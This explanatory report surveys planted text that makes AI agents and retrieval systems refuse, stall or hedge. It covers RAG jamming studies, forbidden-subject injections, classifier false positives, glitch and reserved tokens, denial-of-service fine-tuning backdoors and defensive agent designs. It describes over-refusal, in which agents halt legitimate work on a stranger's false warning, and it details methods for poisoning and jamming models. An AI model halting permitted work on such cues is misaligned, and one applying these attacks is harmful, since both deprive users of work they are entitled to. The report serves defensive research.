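An owner who wants no automated visitors would regard those losses as a success. There is a reasonable case for letting owners make that choice. They pay for the servers, and Tori Noble, who defends automated access in a June 2026 article on Techdirt, grants that AI bots can slow websites down or take them offline. The usual barriers have also weakened, because models can solve many of the puzzles meant to keep bots out, and software can imitate an ordinary browser. Planted text costs almost nothing, and an owner can add it without touching anyone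 else's computer.

Noble's main argument is that automated access serves the public. Journalists and researchers use it to investigate discrimination and find security flaws, archives use it to preserve websites, and shoppers use it to compare prices. Since a program that only copies pages has no model that could refuse, planted text would affect only people whose software interprets the page for them, such as a blind person who asks an assistant what a page says or a purchasing clerk comparing three suppliers.

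Those people lose more than they would if the website blocked their agent. If the server returns an error, the agent can report that one supplier was unavailable and continue with the others. A trigger can stop the whole session for as long as the page stays in the history. The person may also see a notice that safety filters have flagged the chat, as Kingsbury did, with nothing to suggest that the website caused it. An owner's right to refuse access to a page is a poor justification for interrupting a stranger's work on other pages.

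The fingerprinting script is harder to defend than Kingsbury's blog. People can choose not to read a blog, but the script runs on visitors' computers, usually without their noticing, and collects information that can identify their browsers. So visitors have good reason to want someone to check what it does. If many legitimate companies put weapons text in their code, such text will also become a less reliable sign of malware.

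Text in a decoy secret does the least harm to bystanders, because hardly anyone has an honest reason to open it. The main risk is to the company's own agents. Tracebit suggests using text that stops only models the company doesn't use. It also argues that an agent with a narrow task is less likely to open the decoy than an intruder searching through every secret. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues require that defenders not break anything or confuse legitimate users. They put their texts in places such as unused configuration fields.

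For public websites, Lee and colleagues suggest planting the text only where an agent could do serious damage, such as account settings, payment pages and bulk data export tools. This would spare people who only want an assistant to read an article, but it would still affect shoppers whose agents have to pay for something.

They regard planted text as a stopgap until websites and agents have a proper way to communicate. Sites would publish their limits in a form that software can read, and agents would prove their identity. An honest agent could then skip a forbidden page and tell its user why. A hostile agent could still pose as an ordinary browser, so owners who fear attackers more than crawlers would have a reason to keep their planted text.

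## Experiments with documents that make AI systems refuse

The website experiments in KillBench planted text on pages that an agent was already visiting. Researchers have studied retrieval systems in more detail. These systems look up documents, such as product reviews, support tickets or internal wiki pages, and use them to answer questions. Outsiders can often add documents to the collection, and one added document may be enough to stop the system from answering a question that the other documents answer well.

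In a typical system, an embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the system receives a question, it converts the question the same way, finds the few documents (often five) with the closest numbers, and gives them to a language model along with the question.

For the attack to work, the system must retrieve the planted document, and the model must then decline to answer even though the genuine documents retrieved with it contain the answer. If the system retrieves the planted document for 80% of the target questions and the model declines in half of those cases, the attack blocks 40% of the target questions.

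### One document against one question

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, allow the attacker only one document per question. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for this kind of system. The attacker can edit that document repeatedly, query the system and read its answers. The attacker knows the exact wording of the target question but not which models the system uses, and cannot change anyone else's documents.

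A business owner might use such an attack to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary, or an employee might use it to hide customers' complaints. A refusal may suit them better than a false answer, because people are used to refusals and a refusal gives them no claim to check.

The researchers took 100 questions from each of two public collections, one with 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and the other with 8.8 million web documents. They counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before they added their document but not afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was an answer, which was not always obvious. In an automatic comparison, one refusal to say how many seasons a television series had was more similar to the system's original answer than to the refusal the researchers were aiming for.

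The system retrieved the planted document for its target question in over 97% of cases, and never for the other questions. The attack's success therefore depended almost entirely on whether the planted document influenced the system more than the genuine ones did.

Shafran and colleagues compared three kinds of text on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A direct instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse blocked answers to between 5% and 90% of the questions, depending on the model, the collection and the reason for refusing that the text asked for. It worked more often when it asked models to say that they lacked information than when it asked them to call a harmless question dangerous. Passages that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for the purpose blocked answers to 1% to 53%. Strings of apparently meaningless words, which a program had optimised against the system's replies, contained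 no instruction but blocked 28% to 73%.

These rates are outdated, since all the models are from 2024 or earlier. Even then, the attack worked much less well on larger models. Texts optimised on the six small models jammed at most 13% of the questions on eight larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Texts optimised directly against GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash jammed three, one and three questions out of ten, respectively. Three out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, so Shafran and colleagues rightly call the results on larger models inconclusive.

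Optimising a text to block one question took an average of 160 rounds with 32 variants per round, or about 5,000 replies from the target system. A public service could notice or limit that much traffic. The planted documents were also easy to detect. Their average perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, was 291, compared with 16 for the honest documents.

Rewording the user's question was another effective defence, and reduced the jamming rate to between 2% and 16%. But rewording also stopped the systems from answering in 5% to 14% of cases where there was no attack, so it may have caused some of the remaining failures.

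### Forbidden text among the documents

The comment in the Hades malware relied on a forbidden subject. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on retrieval systems by planting questions about harmful acts that a well-trained model should refuse to answer. In the main version, the attacker knows the target questions but nothing about the retrieval model, and cannot query the language model or read the collection.

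The planted text also contained wording that redirected the model from the user's question to the forbidden one. The researchers argue that without it, the model might ignore the forbidden question and answer from the honest documents. The attack is therefore partly a prompt injection, although the attacker wants the model to refuse the planted request.

Suo and colleagues tested eight models on thousands of questions from three collections, with one planted text per question. They discarded questions that the system could not answer before the attack. The table shows their results for GPT-4 and for Llama-2-7B, a small open model. The retrieval rates follow from the study's two success rates, one for all target questions and one for only the questions where the system retrieved the planted text.

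| Collection | Planted text retrieved | GPT-4 blocked when text was retrieved | GPT-4 blocked, all target questions | Llama-2-7B blocked, all target questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 100% | 79% | 79% | 97% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 27% | 25% | 69% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 25% | 58% |

GPT-4's result on HotpotQA is the exception. Its questions require combining facts from several documents, and the system had failed on 43% of them before the attack, compared with 13% in each of the other collections. The honest documents probably gave the model less useful evidence, so the planted text had less to outweigh. The 25% result on the other two collections may be a better guide to how GPT-4 handled ordinary questions.

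It is harder to tell how much of the effect came from the forbidden subject. The researchers also planted passages that GPT-4 had written to cause a refusal without mentioning anything forbidden, and these blocked GPT-4 on only 1.6% of the HotpotQA questions. But these passages also lacked the redirecting wording, so either difference could explain the gap. Testing a text that redirected the model to a harmless question would have helped show which difference mattered. The researchers also counted replies such as "I don't know" as successes, though these need not involve a safety rule.

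Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, report a benchmark rather than an attack. They asked models harmless questions on subjects such as medicine, chemistry and law, and placed harmful passages among the retrieved documents without instructing the models to consult them. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%.

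Harmful text can therefore make some models refuse just by being present. Two models of similar size differed widely, which suggests that training matters a great deal. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages increased, and most often for chemistry. Extending a bundle from three passages to seven, with the same pattern of harmful and harmless ones, increased refusals by roughly 20% to 25%.

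The 53.4% figure probably overstates the danger from a single planted document. In a fifth of the test cases, every passage was harmful and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, so declining may have been reasonable. An attacker who plants one document among five is less likely to cause a refusal.

### Vague answers instead of refusals

The closest thing to a 2026 replication of Shafran and colleagues' work is *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers adapted the earlier attack to produce evasive answers instead of refusals and ran it on two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. Between 5% and 51% of the replies were refusals or otherwise useless. This was not a clean replication, because both the attack and the measure of success differed from the original study's. The models were also as old as those in the original study.

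Their own attack aims at what they call soft failure, in which the system responds fluently and on topic but avoids a definite answer. For example, when asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", the system discusses the song but says that the sources conflict. The attacker again adds one document per question and sees only the system's replies.

A language model scored the usefulness of each reply. Scores from 2 to 3.5 counted as soft failures, and lower scores counted as hard failures, such as refusals. About 80% to 98% of replies from the three older models were soft failures, and fewer than 15% were hard failures. Documents optimised on Llama-2-7B also caused soft failures in 67% of replies from GPT-4.1 mini and 71% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025.

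These rates are much higher than the transfer rates of up to 13% in the 2024 study, but the two measures differ. A hedged reply with some useful information can count as a soft failure, whereas Shafran and colleagues counted only replies that did not answer the question. The newer result is good evidence that a planted document can make fairly recent models less useful, but it doesn't show that they would refuse two thirds of the time.

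Soft failures are a particular problem for agents because the program receives normal-looking text and no refusal code. For example, an agent comparing suppliers for the purchasing clerk might report that one supplier's delivery terms were disputed, and the clerk might assume that the supplier had published contradictory terms. A standard refusal classifier found almost no refusals among the replies in this study. Perplexity did not reliably expose the planted documents either, and on a set of financial questions they read more naturally than the honest ones.

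Studies disagree about whether adding more clean documents weakens these attacks. When Shafran and colleagues increased the number of retrieved documents from three to ten, the jamming rate fell from 72% to 26% for Vicuna-7B, but only from 60% to 51% for Llama-2-7B. In Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues' study, Mistral-7B's soft failures rose from 86% to 92% as the number of documents grew from four to ten, and Suo and colleagues also found that their attack worked better with more documents. Clean text may dilute a meaningless string but have less effect on a document that gives a reason to distrust the other sources.

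### Harmless requests that a classifier blocks

The retrieval studies mostly tested the language model itself rather than a separate safety classifier. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (October 2024, revised April 2025), Zhang, Xiong and Mao looked for text that causes false positives, where a safeguard mistakes a harmless request for a dangerous one.

In their best-known result, adding about 30 characters of text to harmless requests made Llama Guard 3, Meta's open classifier, block over 97% of them. The requests included programming, mathematics and reading comprehension tasks. The added text looked innocuous, so a search for mentions of weapons or other obviously dangerous subjects would probably not find it. The attacker needed the classifier's parameters to produce the text. Meta publishes these, but some companies keep theirs private. The researchers also tested attacks in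 which the attacker could only query the safeguard.

All these attacks require more access than an attacker gets by publishing a web page. In two of the four scenarios, the attacker puts text into the user's prompt template, stored text that the user's software adds to every request. To do that, the attacker must break into the user's computer or persuade the user to install a doctored template. In the other two, the attacker poisons the data used to train the model, in one case to plant a hidden trigger that the attacker later adds to requests.

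Someone who can edit a user's configuration files could often stop the software more simply. The researchers reply that their method is harder to notice than shutting the program down, which is fair, since the user would see what looked like ordinary safety refusals. But the 97% figure covers only requests that already contain the text, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker could get it there.

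An attacker might find it easier to target an agent. If a short text of this kind also worked inside a long web page, an agent that fetched the page once would be affected much as it would be by a doctored template, until the program cleared the history.

A planted document can also slow down guard models, which check an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports slowdowns of up to 148 times.

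### Tests on agents that use tools

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured denial-of-service attacks on tool-using agents in *AgentDojo*, a test environment with 97 tasks in simulated email, messaging, banking and travel services. The agent has to choose tools to complete a task, and some of the tool results contain an attacker's text. A program then checks the state of the simulated services, so the result does not depend on another model's judgement.

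Most of the tests used injections that tried to make the agent do something for the attacker, such as send money. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried five texts meant only to stop the agent. One told it to stop, one swore at it, one claimed that the tool result contained illegal material, one asked it to solve a captcha, and one asked it to email somebody an offensive message. None of the five clearly kept the agent from its original task more often than the ordinary injection did.

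The ordinary injection reduced GPT-4o's task completion rate from 69% to 50% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 78% to 51%. These drops do not show how often the agents stopped, because a run also counted as a failure if the agent kept working on the wrong task, or if it completed the user's task but also did something harmful.

The models tested date from 2024, and five handwritten texts are a small sample. The researchers also did not optimise their texts, as Shafran and colleagues had done. The experiment shows that crude attempts to stop an agent worked no better than attempts to take it over, but it doesn't show how well a more carefully chosen text would work.

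One of the defences in AgentDojo made agents easier to stop. A separate model checked each tool result for injections and aborted the run if it found one. With this detector, GPT-4o completed 21% of its tasks under attack, compared with 50% without any defence. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector's many false positives. But correct detections also abort the run, so an attacker can stop the agent by planting an injection that the detector recognises.

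Later work treats stopping the agent as a goal of the attack. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a security benchmark, lists ending a task early as a denial-of-service goal, along with endless loops and malformed output. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies planted content that makes a tool-using agent refuse legitimate work. As in the web-page case, the attacker controls only material the agent later reads, such as documents, tool results and metadata.

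The study found that telling an agent to put caution first can backfire, most of all in models that otherwise resisted the planted content well. This is plausible because an agent that treats any sign of risk as a reason to stop gives more weight to a stranger's false warning. The researchers also tested telling agents to consider a warning's source and verify the warning before abstaining.

This finding, from November 2026, bears on the older question of whether safer models are easier to stop. Shafran and colleagues noticed that Llama-2-7B was the most vulnerable to jamming in their tests and also the most trustworthy on the DecodingTrust benchmark. But they could compare only three models on that benchmark, and other safety benchmarks showed no such pattern. Of the eight models Suo and colleagues tested, GPT-4 was the most resistant on two of the three collections. The evidence that a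 cautious instruction can make an agent easier to stop is more persuasive than the evidence that safer models are generally more vulnerable, because a ranking of different models can't separate the effect of safety training from their other differences.

### From laboratory rates to deployed agents

None of these retrieval studies repeats the original refusal attack on the leading models of 2026, and many of their highest rates come from small models that few companies would now choose for an agent. So the old percentages are a poor guide to how a new system would behave. The weakness remains, though, since Tracebit and the KillBench researchers stopped much newer models with planted text. The agents in their tests were mostly carrying out harmful tasks, which gave the models another reason to refuse.

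How much retrieval matters also depends on the agent's job. If the agent searches the web, the planted page has to rank well in a search engine, and the attacker doesn't know exactly what the agent will type. A retrieval rate of 97%, measured with the exact question and one added document, probably overstates how often that page would be retrieved. But if the clerk names the three suppliers, the agent will open their pages regardless of search ranking, and each supplier controls its own page.

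In malware triage, the agent has to examine the attacker's file. The file doesn't need to be retrieved first, and there may be no legitimate document beside it. A low success rate in a retrieval experiment is therefore weak evidence that a malware scanner is safe. Talos's tests on malware, where the best methods worked in about 35% of runs, are closer to this situation.

Unlike the tested retrieval systems, which made one search and gave one answer, an agent can also change its search terms or open another source when it finds a page unhelpful. This should make an agent harder to stop with a document that merely claims the answer is unknown. These options help much less if a classifier has blocked the request and the planted page is still in the agent's history.

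A model can read four honest documents and disregard a planted fifth, but a classifier may block the whole request because of one passage. Experiments on open models without a classifier miss this kind of refusal. Shafran and colleagues encountered it by accident, in a test with no planted document, when Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where *Sex and the City* takes place. The question itself had triggered a filter for sexually explicit content.

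## Glitch tokens, reserved tokens and triggers planted in training

In early 2023, some glitch tokens made ChatGPT stall. In newer models they mostly cause wrong answers, and there seems to be no public record of anyone using one to stop a working agent. The idea that a single strange word can freeze a language model is popular, and some users wrongly suspected a glitch token when ChatGPT broke off at the name "David Mayer".

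There is better evidence that reserved markers in a document can crash the software around a model, and that an attacker who can influence a model's training can teach it to get stuck when it reads a chosen phrase.

### How a token can miss its training

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. To build a vocabulary, a program starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. After tens of thousands of repetitions, most common words have their own entries. The tokeniser splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

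The model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts these numbers whenever the token appears. If a token hardly ever appears, its numbers stay near their starting values or shrink towards zero, and the model learns almost nothing about it.

This can happen because developers often build the vocabulary from a smaller, different sample of text than they use to train the model. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced some odd entries in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, to single documents. One document showed how long a Java variable name can be, and that name added several long tokens to the vocabulary.

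Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rastructure", which the tokeniser of Qwen3.8-27B, an open Chinese model, forms while building "Infrastructure". The tokeniser usually completes the longer word, so the fragment rarely reaches the model on its own.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found the best-known glitch tokens by accident while grouping the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the similarity of their embeddings. The same few strings kept turning up as the tokens nearest the centre of each group, whatever the group was about. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp". ChatGPT replied "distribute" when they asked it to repeat that string.

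They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary and gave ChatGPT the few thousand tokens that had caused trouble. This left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were mostly parts of familiar words, and ChatGPT completed the word instead of repeating the part. The other 133 or so had stranger effects. The GPT-3 model replied that it could not hear the user, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user. Its replies to the same prompt also varied, even at a setting that should have made them identical.

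ChatGPT could not repeat most of the strange tokens. It typically wrote an opening quotation mark and then stalled, which may be the source of the idea that a word can freeze a model. But the effect was unstable, and over a few weeks the response to one token changed from "Followers" to "406" and then to a stall. By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT.

These stalls happened when somebody asked ChatGPT to repeat the token. An agent looking for delivery terms on a supplier's page would have little reason to repeat it, so a planted token might have had no effect. Rumbelow and Watkins did not test this.

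They suggested, as a possible and partial explanation, that the vocabulary came partly from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs that OpenAI later left out of the training text.

### How common glitch tokens are

Land and Bartolo found strong support for that explanation in a search of many open models. They ranked each model's tokens by how untrained their embeddings looked, took the most suspicious 2%, and prompted the model to repeat them. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. In a typical model, this test confirmed 5% to 50% of the tokens tried, or 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary.

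OLMo's developers publish its training data, which made it possible to check the method. The embeddings predicted well how often each token occurred in that data. The number of confirmed tokens also depended on where a model's tokeniser came from. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the tokeniser from the model's own training data, had 10. Qwen1.5-32B, which used an extended version of OpenAI's tokeniser, had 2,450.

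Tang and colleagues report much higher shares, between 12% and 20% of the vocabulary, for ten open models, several of them from 2026. This is partly because their test is broader. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails at any one of repeating it, spelling it or counting its characters. For 15% to 29% of these tokens, depending on the model, the model failed only at counting, which is weak evidence that it can't use them.

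Still, many of the tokens caused errors in more practical tasks. The researchers sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and tested whether the model could answer a question about a name, copy text exactly and complete an identifier in code. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 71% of the tokens. In one example, a model confused an icon library with a fort-building game because the library's name was a glitch token. An agent that made such a mistake would probably keep working and give its user a wrong answer.

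Tang and colleagues also name GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as recent models with glitch tokens. The Opus 5 example is doubtful. It comes from a forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, about a short phrase that sometimes made Claude write as if it were continuing the user's prompt. One user got this result about 70% of the time, while another failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website but succeeded through the API. The phrase consists of common words, so a poorly trained token is an unlikely cause.

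Tang and colleagues cite a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop in GPT-6. A planted string that reliably caused such a loop could stall an agent. But they did not test for this in their experiments, which covered only open models and limited each reply to 64 tokens.

### A poor tool for sabotage

To use a glitch token, an attacker has to know which tokeniser the agent's model uses. According to the documentation for garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses, models with the same tokeniser are likely to have trouble repeating the same tokens. However, Land and Bartolo confirmed "SolidGoldMagikarp" as a problem token in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokeniser, but not in GPT-2.

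The surrounding text also affects whether a glitch token works. An extra space before the string can make the tokeniser split it differently, so the model never receives the glitch token. An attacker can't easily control this on a web page, because the agent's software may change the spacing when it extracts the text.

An attacker's list of glitch tokens can become useless when a model's vocabulary changes. Land and Bartolo found strings that caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none of them affected the Claude 3 models, which apparently used a different tokeniser. OpenAI's new tokeniser for GPT-4o had its own glitch tokens, including one that seemed to make the model produce an end-of-text marker. The marker could cut a reply short, so this token is the best candidate for a glitch token that stops an agent. Land and Bartolo mention agents that read outside data as a reason to worry about glitch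 tokens, but they did not test agents.

There is some evidence that glitch tokens depend less on one tokeniser than this suggests. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that some tokens increased unsafe output across different model families and tokenisers. Their finding concerns unsafe output, so it doesn't show that a token that stalls one model would stall another.

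A model's operator can also repair glitch tokens without retraining the model. Tang and colleagues' method, GlitchPatch, looks for another way to split each problem string into tokens that the model handles well, then uses that split whenever the string appears. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average and left normal tokens unchanged. Building the replacement table took 0.4 to 2.1 hours on eight graphics processors, and the operator has to rebuild it after changing the model or its tokeniser.

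Kenneth Yeung of the AI security company HiddenLayer considers the impact of glitch tokens today "often minimal". *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026) gives one example against GPT-3.5 in Tensor Trust, a game in which players attack and defend prompts, and another in which a token from the Qwen3 tokeniser replaces a letter in a string. Neither example involves stopping a working agent, and attackers who want to do that have better options, such as text about weapons.

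### Reserved tokens in ordinary documents

Reserved tokens, such as the markers for the end of a text or the start of a user's turn, work as commands to the software around the model. An ordinary document, such as a programming guide, may contain the same characters. Land and Bartolo unexpectedly found signs that models had seen some of these markers in training, and thought the likely source was guides and code about language models.

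If a tokeniser converts those characters into the real marker, a stranger's page could end a text early or imitate a new turn. According to a comment in the source code of tiktoken, OpenAI's tokeniser library, special tokens can trick a model into doing something its operator doesn't want (GeneNetwork hosts a copy of the code). By default, tiktoken prevents this by raising an error, but a few characters in a document can then crash a program that doesn't handle the error.

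In April 2023 a similar error affected LangChain, a library for building programs that use language models. Sam (2023) describes the error in *Add allowed and disallowed special arguments to BaseOpenAI*. A LangChain program for answering questions from documents failed when it encountered an end-of-prompt marker. The error came from a function that only counts tokens, so the text did not have to reach the model to cause it. Sam does not say whether the marker was in the question or in a document, but it would cause the same error in either.

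LangChain had offered no way to change tiktoken's behaviour, so Sam (username samcarmen) added the missing settings. The new code still rejected all reserved markers by default, so developers had to know about the problem to avoid it. In May 2024 a user asked OpenAI to give the error tiktoken raises for these markers its own type, so that programs could more easily distinguish them from other invalid input.

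The standard fix is to treat any marker found in a document as ordinary text. torchtune, PyTorch's library for adapting language models, uses tiktoken to encode the marker's characters like any others, then adds the real start and end markers separately, as numbers. The model can still read and discuss a marker in a document, but the marker doesn't work as a command.

This fix doesn't cover markers that appear in some other way. StarCoder2's vocabulary lacked an entry for one rare byte, and Land and Bartolo found that its tokeniser replaced that byte with the end-of-text marker. The model can also produce a marker itself. In *HarmonyError*, a thread on the forum for the model-serving program vLLM, a user reports that one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models produced a reserved token where the software expected a different one, and that the software then raised an error in the middle of the reply.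 A response in the thread calls this a known issue.

According to the abstract of *Token Injection*, a 2025 Black Hat talk, a prompt made up entirely of reserved tokens could crash several widely used programs for running models, which could interrupt service for everyone on the same server. The attacker sends this prompt directly. In a planted document, other text would surround the tokens, and the abstract doesn't report a test of that.

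Very long text can also stall a program before a model reads it. In *A warning about tiktoken, BPE, and OpenAI models*, Willison (2024) relays a warning from the programmer Tom MacWright that tiktoken's running time grows faster than the length of its input. A string of 100,000 characters could therefore tie up a program that was only checking whether the text was too long. Willison advises developers to cut text to a character limit before counting its tokens.

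### Triggers planted in training

An attacker who can influence a model's training can plant a weakness rather than look for an existing one. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who adds poisoned examples during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use.

Gao and colleagues first tried to get very long replies without any poisoning. They gave seven models 125 prompts with requests such as to repeat a word thousands of times. The models refused or stopped early, and their average reply lengths stayed below 2,000 tokens. They concluded that the length of the replies in a model's fine-tuning data limits how much the model will write.

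In their first attack, the attacker can supply fine-tuning data but can't control how the company trains the model. For less than a dollar, the researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o on nine normal examples and one very long repetition. When they asked the model to repeat something, it always wrote 16,384 tokens, the maximum. A version trained on ten normal examples averaged 489. The poisoned model's answers to other questions stayed roughly the same in length and quality. Somebody has to ask for a repetition to set off the long output, so this attack has no hidden trigger.

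The second attack adds a trigger but requires much more access. The attacker controls the data and the training method, then publishes the finished model for others to download. Gao and colleagues used a short phrase that named a year as the trigger and put it in 1% of the training examples.

A model normally ends its reply by producing an end token. The researchers removed this token from the poisoned examples and trained the model to avoid it. Training tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, and for the poisoned examples they used:

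loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of log p(end)

Here p(end) is the probability that the model ends its reply at a given position, and the average covers every position in the reply. The added term shrinks as these probabilities fall, so the model learns not to stop. The number λ sets the weight of this term in training. With λ at 0.001, the poisoned Llama-2-7B wrote about 130 tokens after the trigger, much like a normal model. At 0.01 it wrote about 13,600, and at 0.1 it reached the limit of 16,384.

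The table shows the average reply lengths in tokens for one set of test prompts, with λ at 1.

| Model | Normal model, with trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 135 | 133 | 16,384 |
| Llama-2-13B | 117 | 147 | 13,658 |
| Llama-3-8B | 153 | 164 | 15,566 |
| Mistral-7B | 125 | 137 | 16,384 |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote only slightly more than normal ones and scored about the same for quality. A company that tested a downloaded model on ordinary prompts would therefore be unlikely to notice the poisoning.

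Gao and colleagues also poisoned models for three kinds of agent. They taught programming agents to write a program with an endless loop whenever the trigger appeared, and two Llama-2 models did so in every test. They taught agents that control an operating system to run a command that waits for more than a day. This worked in 90% of tests with a 7-billion-parameter model and all tests with a 13-billion-parameter one.

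For shopping agents, the attacker also has to place a product with a broken purchase button on the website. The agents then repeatedly tried to buy it, and the attack had success rates of 97% and 100%. None of the agents showed the planted behaviour without the trigger.

These rates measure whether an agent took the action the attacker wanted, not how long it stayed stuck. A time limit on commands would end the day-long wait. The operating-system and shopping tests also used a much larger share of poisoned data, 20%. An attacker could hardly slip that much into a carefully checked collection.

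If a company installs a poisoned model, a stranger might be able to activate the planted behaviour by putting the trigger phrase on a web page that the agent reads. Gao and colleagues put the trigger in the user's instructions, so they didn't test this. If it worked, clearing the agent's history would help only until the agent read the phrase again, because the planted behaviour is in the model.

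## Designing agents that survive a planted refusal

Developers can do little about a trigger trained into a model except replace the model, but they can defend against other kinds of planted text by changing the program around the model. A web page passes through a fetching tool and perhaps a filter before it reaches the model, and another part of the program then acts on the model's reply. Developers can protect the agent at each of these steps, though some defences also give attackers a new way to stop the agent.

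### Filtering tool results

The simplest defence is to remove a known string before the model sees it. After the Wikipedia outage, Tom's operator did this with Anthropic's refusal string, and clawtom proposed a version for all NanoClaw users. The proposed version is a hook, a short function that the agent program calls each time a tool finishes, and it needs almost no compute. It searches the whole result, including nested fields, and replaces the string with a placeholder, so the model still receives the rest.

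The reviewer who found that the first version did nothing also objected that it looked only for the exact string, so extra spaces, different capitals or lookalike characters would get past it. In response, clawtom made the search ignore capitals. The filter only has to catch text that triggers the vendor's own check, and an altered string may not have stopped Claude, so this weakness mattered less than the hook's limited coverage. The hook covered only web fetches and web searches, but Tom's runner also read email and GitHub, where the string could have done the same damage.

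OpenClaw's filter had a similar gap when the program was still called Clawdbot. If the model came from Anthropic, the filter put spaces into the string and added a note to mark the change. It did this only in the current message, so strings in earlier turns got through, and strings in tool results presumably did too. That may be why it did not protect Fiu, the assistant that read strangers' email.

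A list of strings can't cover ordinary language about weapons. Whenever a defender blocks one paragraph, an attacker can write another in any language the model reads. Blocking the whole subject would take another classifier, which could mistake a chemical supplier's safety sheet for planted text. A list would have helped against Hades and GuardBreaker only after the first reports and against exact copies. It would have worked better against the FRUITSHELL comment, which other attackers copied word for word.

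Developers can also limit what a tool returns. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, the researcher tried to plant a false warning in 63 tasks. In 12 of them, the warning never reached the agent because the tools did not return the text field containing it. If the purchasing clerk's agent received only a price, a delivery time and a minimum order from each supplier, a stranger would have little room to plant a paragraph about nerve agents. But the clerk would miss anything that did not fit those fields, such as a notice that the terms change in January.

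### Fetching and reasoning separately

Tom suggests fetching pages in a separate process, so that if it crashes, the reasoning process never receives the page. This would contain a crash like the one a reserved marker caused in LangChain. It does less against a refusal string, which has no effect on a program that only downloads the page. To contain a refusal, the separate process has to include a model that reads the page and passes on only what the main agent needs.

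Anthropic describes two ways to protect an agent's main model from planted text. In its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork, a small, fast model can inspect tool results before they enter the main model's context. A sub-agent, a second agent that works for the first, can also read untrusted material and return structured facts instead of the raw text. If the sub-agent refuses to process a page, the main agent can continue without it.

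This requires at least one extra model call per page, and the summary may leave out something important. Anthropic says inspection adds delay and is imperfect. It also warns that the main agent may trust a sub-agent's report too much because the report comes from inside the system.

Attackers can also target the inspecting model, as the slowdowns reported by Zhou and colleagues show, so it needs its own time limit. If it finds an injection, the program should remove the item containing it and continue, rather than abort the whole run as the detector in AgentDojo did.

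Anthropic made a related change to Cowork, which does office work on a user's computer. At first, the agent's loop ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the agent from the real one. If the virtual machine failed to start, the user could not use Cowork. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Now, if the virtual machine fails to start, the agent can still answer the user and help find the fault.

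### One document per call

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents that resist injections. One of them, map-reduce, gives each document to a separate model call that has no tools, and a second step combines the results. In the paper's example, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate call for each file reports only whether it contains an invoice, so a malicious file can affect only the answer about itself.

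The researchers intended the pattern to stop injected commands, but it also limits how much work a refusal can stop. Suppose an agent has to sort 1,000 documents, and five of them, at random positions in the set, contain text that always causes a refusal. If the agent reads one document per call, it loses only those five.

An agent that reads 1,000 documents at 20 per call needs 50 calls. Five tainted documents can spoil at most five of those calls, so the agent loses at most 100 documents, or 10%. The average loss is about 96 documents, because two tainted documents sometimes fall into the same call.

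The result is much worse if the agent reads all the documents in one session and never removes anything from its history, because the first tainted document then stops all later work. The five tainted documents divide the 995 clean ones into six stretches, counting those before the first and after the last. Because the positions are random, the agent completes an average of 995 ÷ 6, or about 166, documents before it stops. In about half of all random orders, it completes fewer than 130.

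| Arrangement | Documents lost on average | Most that five tainted documents can stop |
|---|---|---|
| One document per call | 5 | 5 |
| 20 documents per call | 96 | 100 |
| One session that keeps its history | 834 | 1,000 |

An attacker may choose where the tainted documents go. A tainted email at the front of the queue stops the third arrangement before it completes anything. By putting one tainted document in each of the 50 batches, an attacker could stop all 50 calls in the second arrangement, while the first would lose only those 50 documents.

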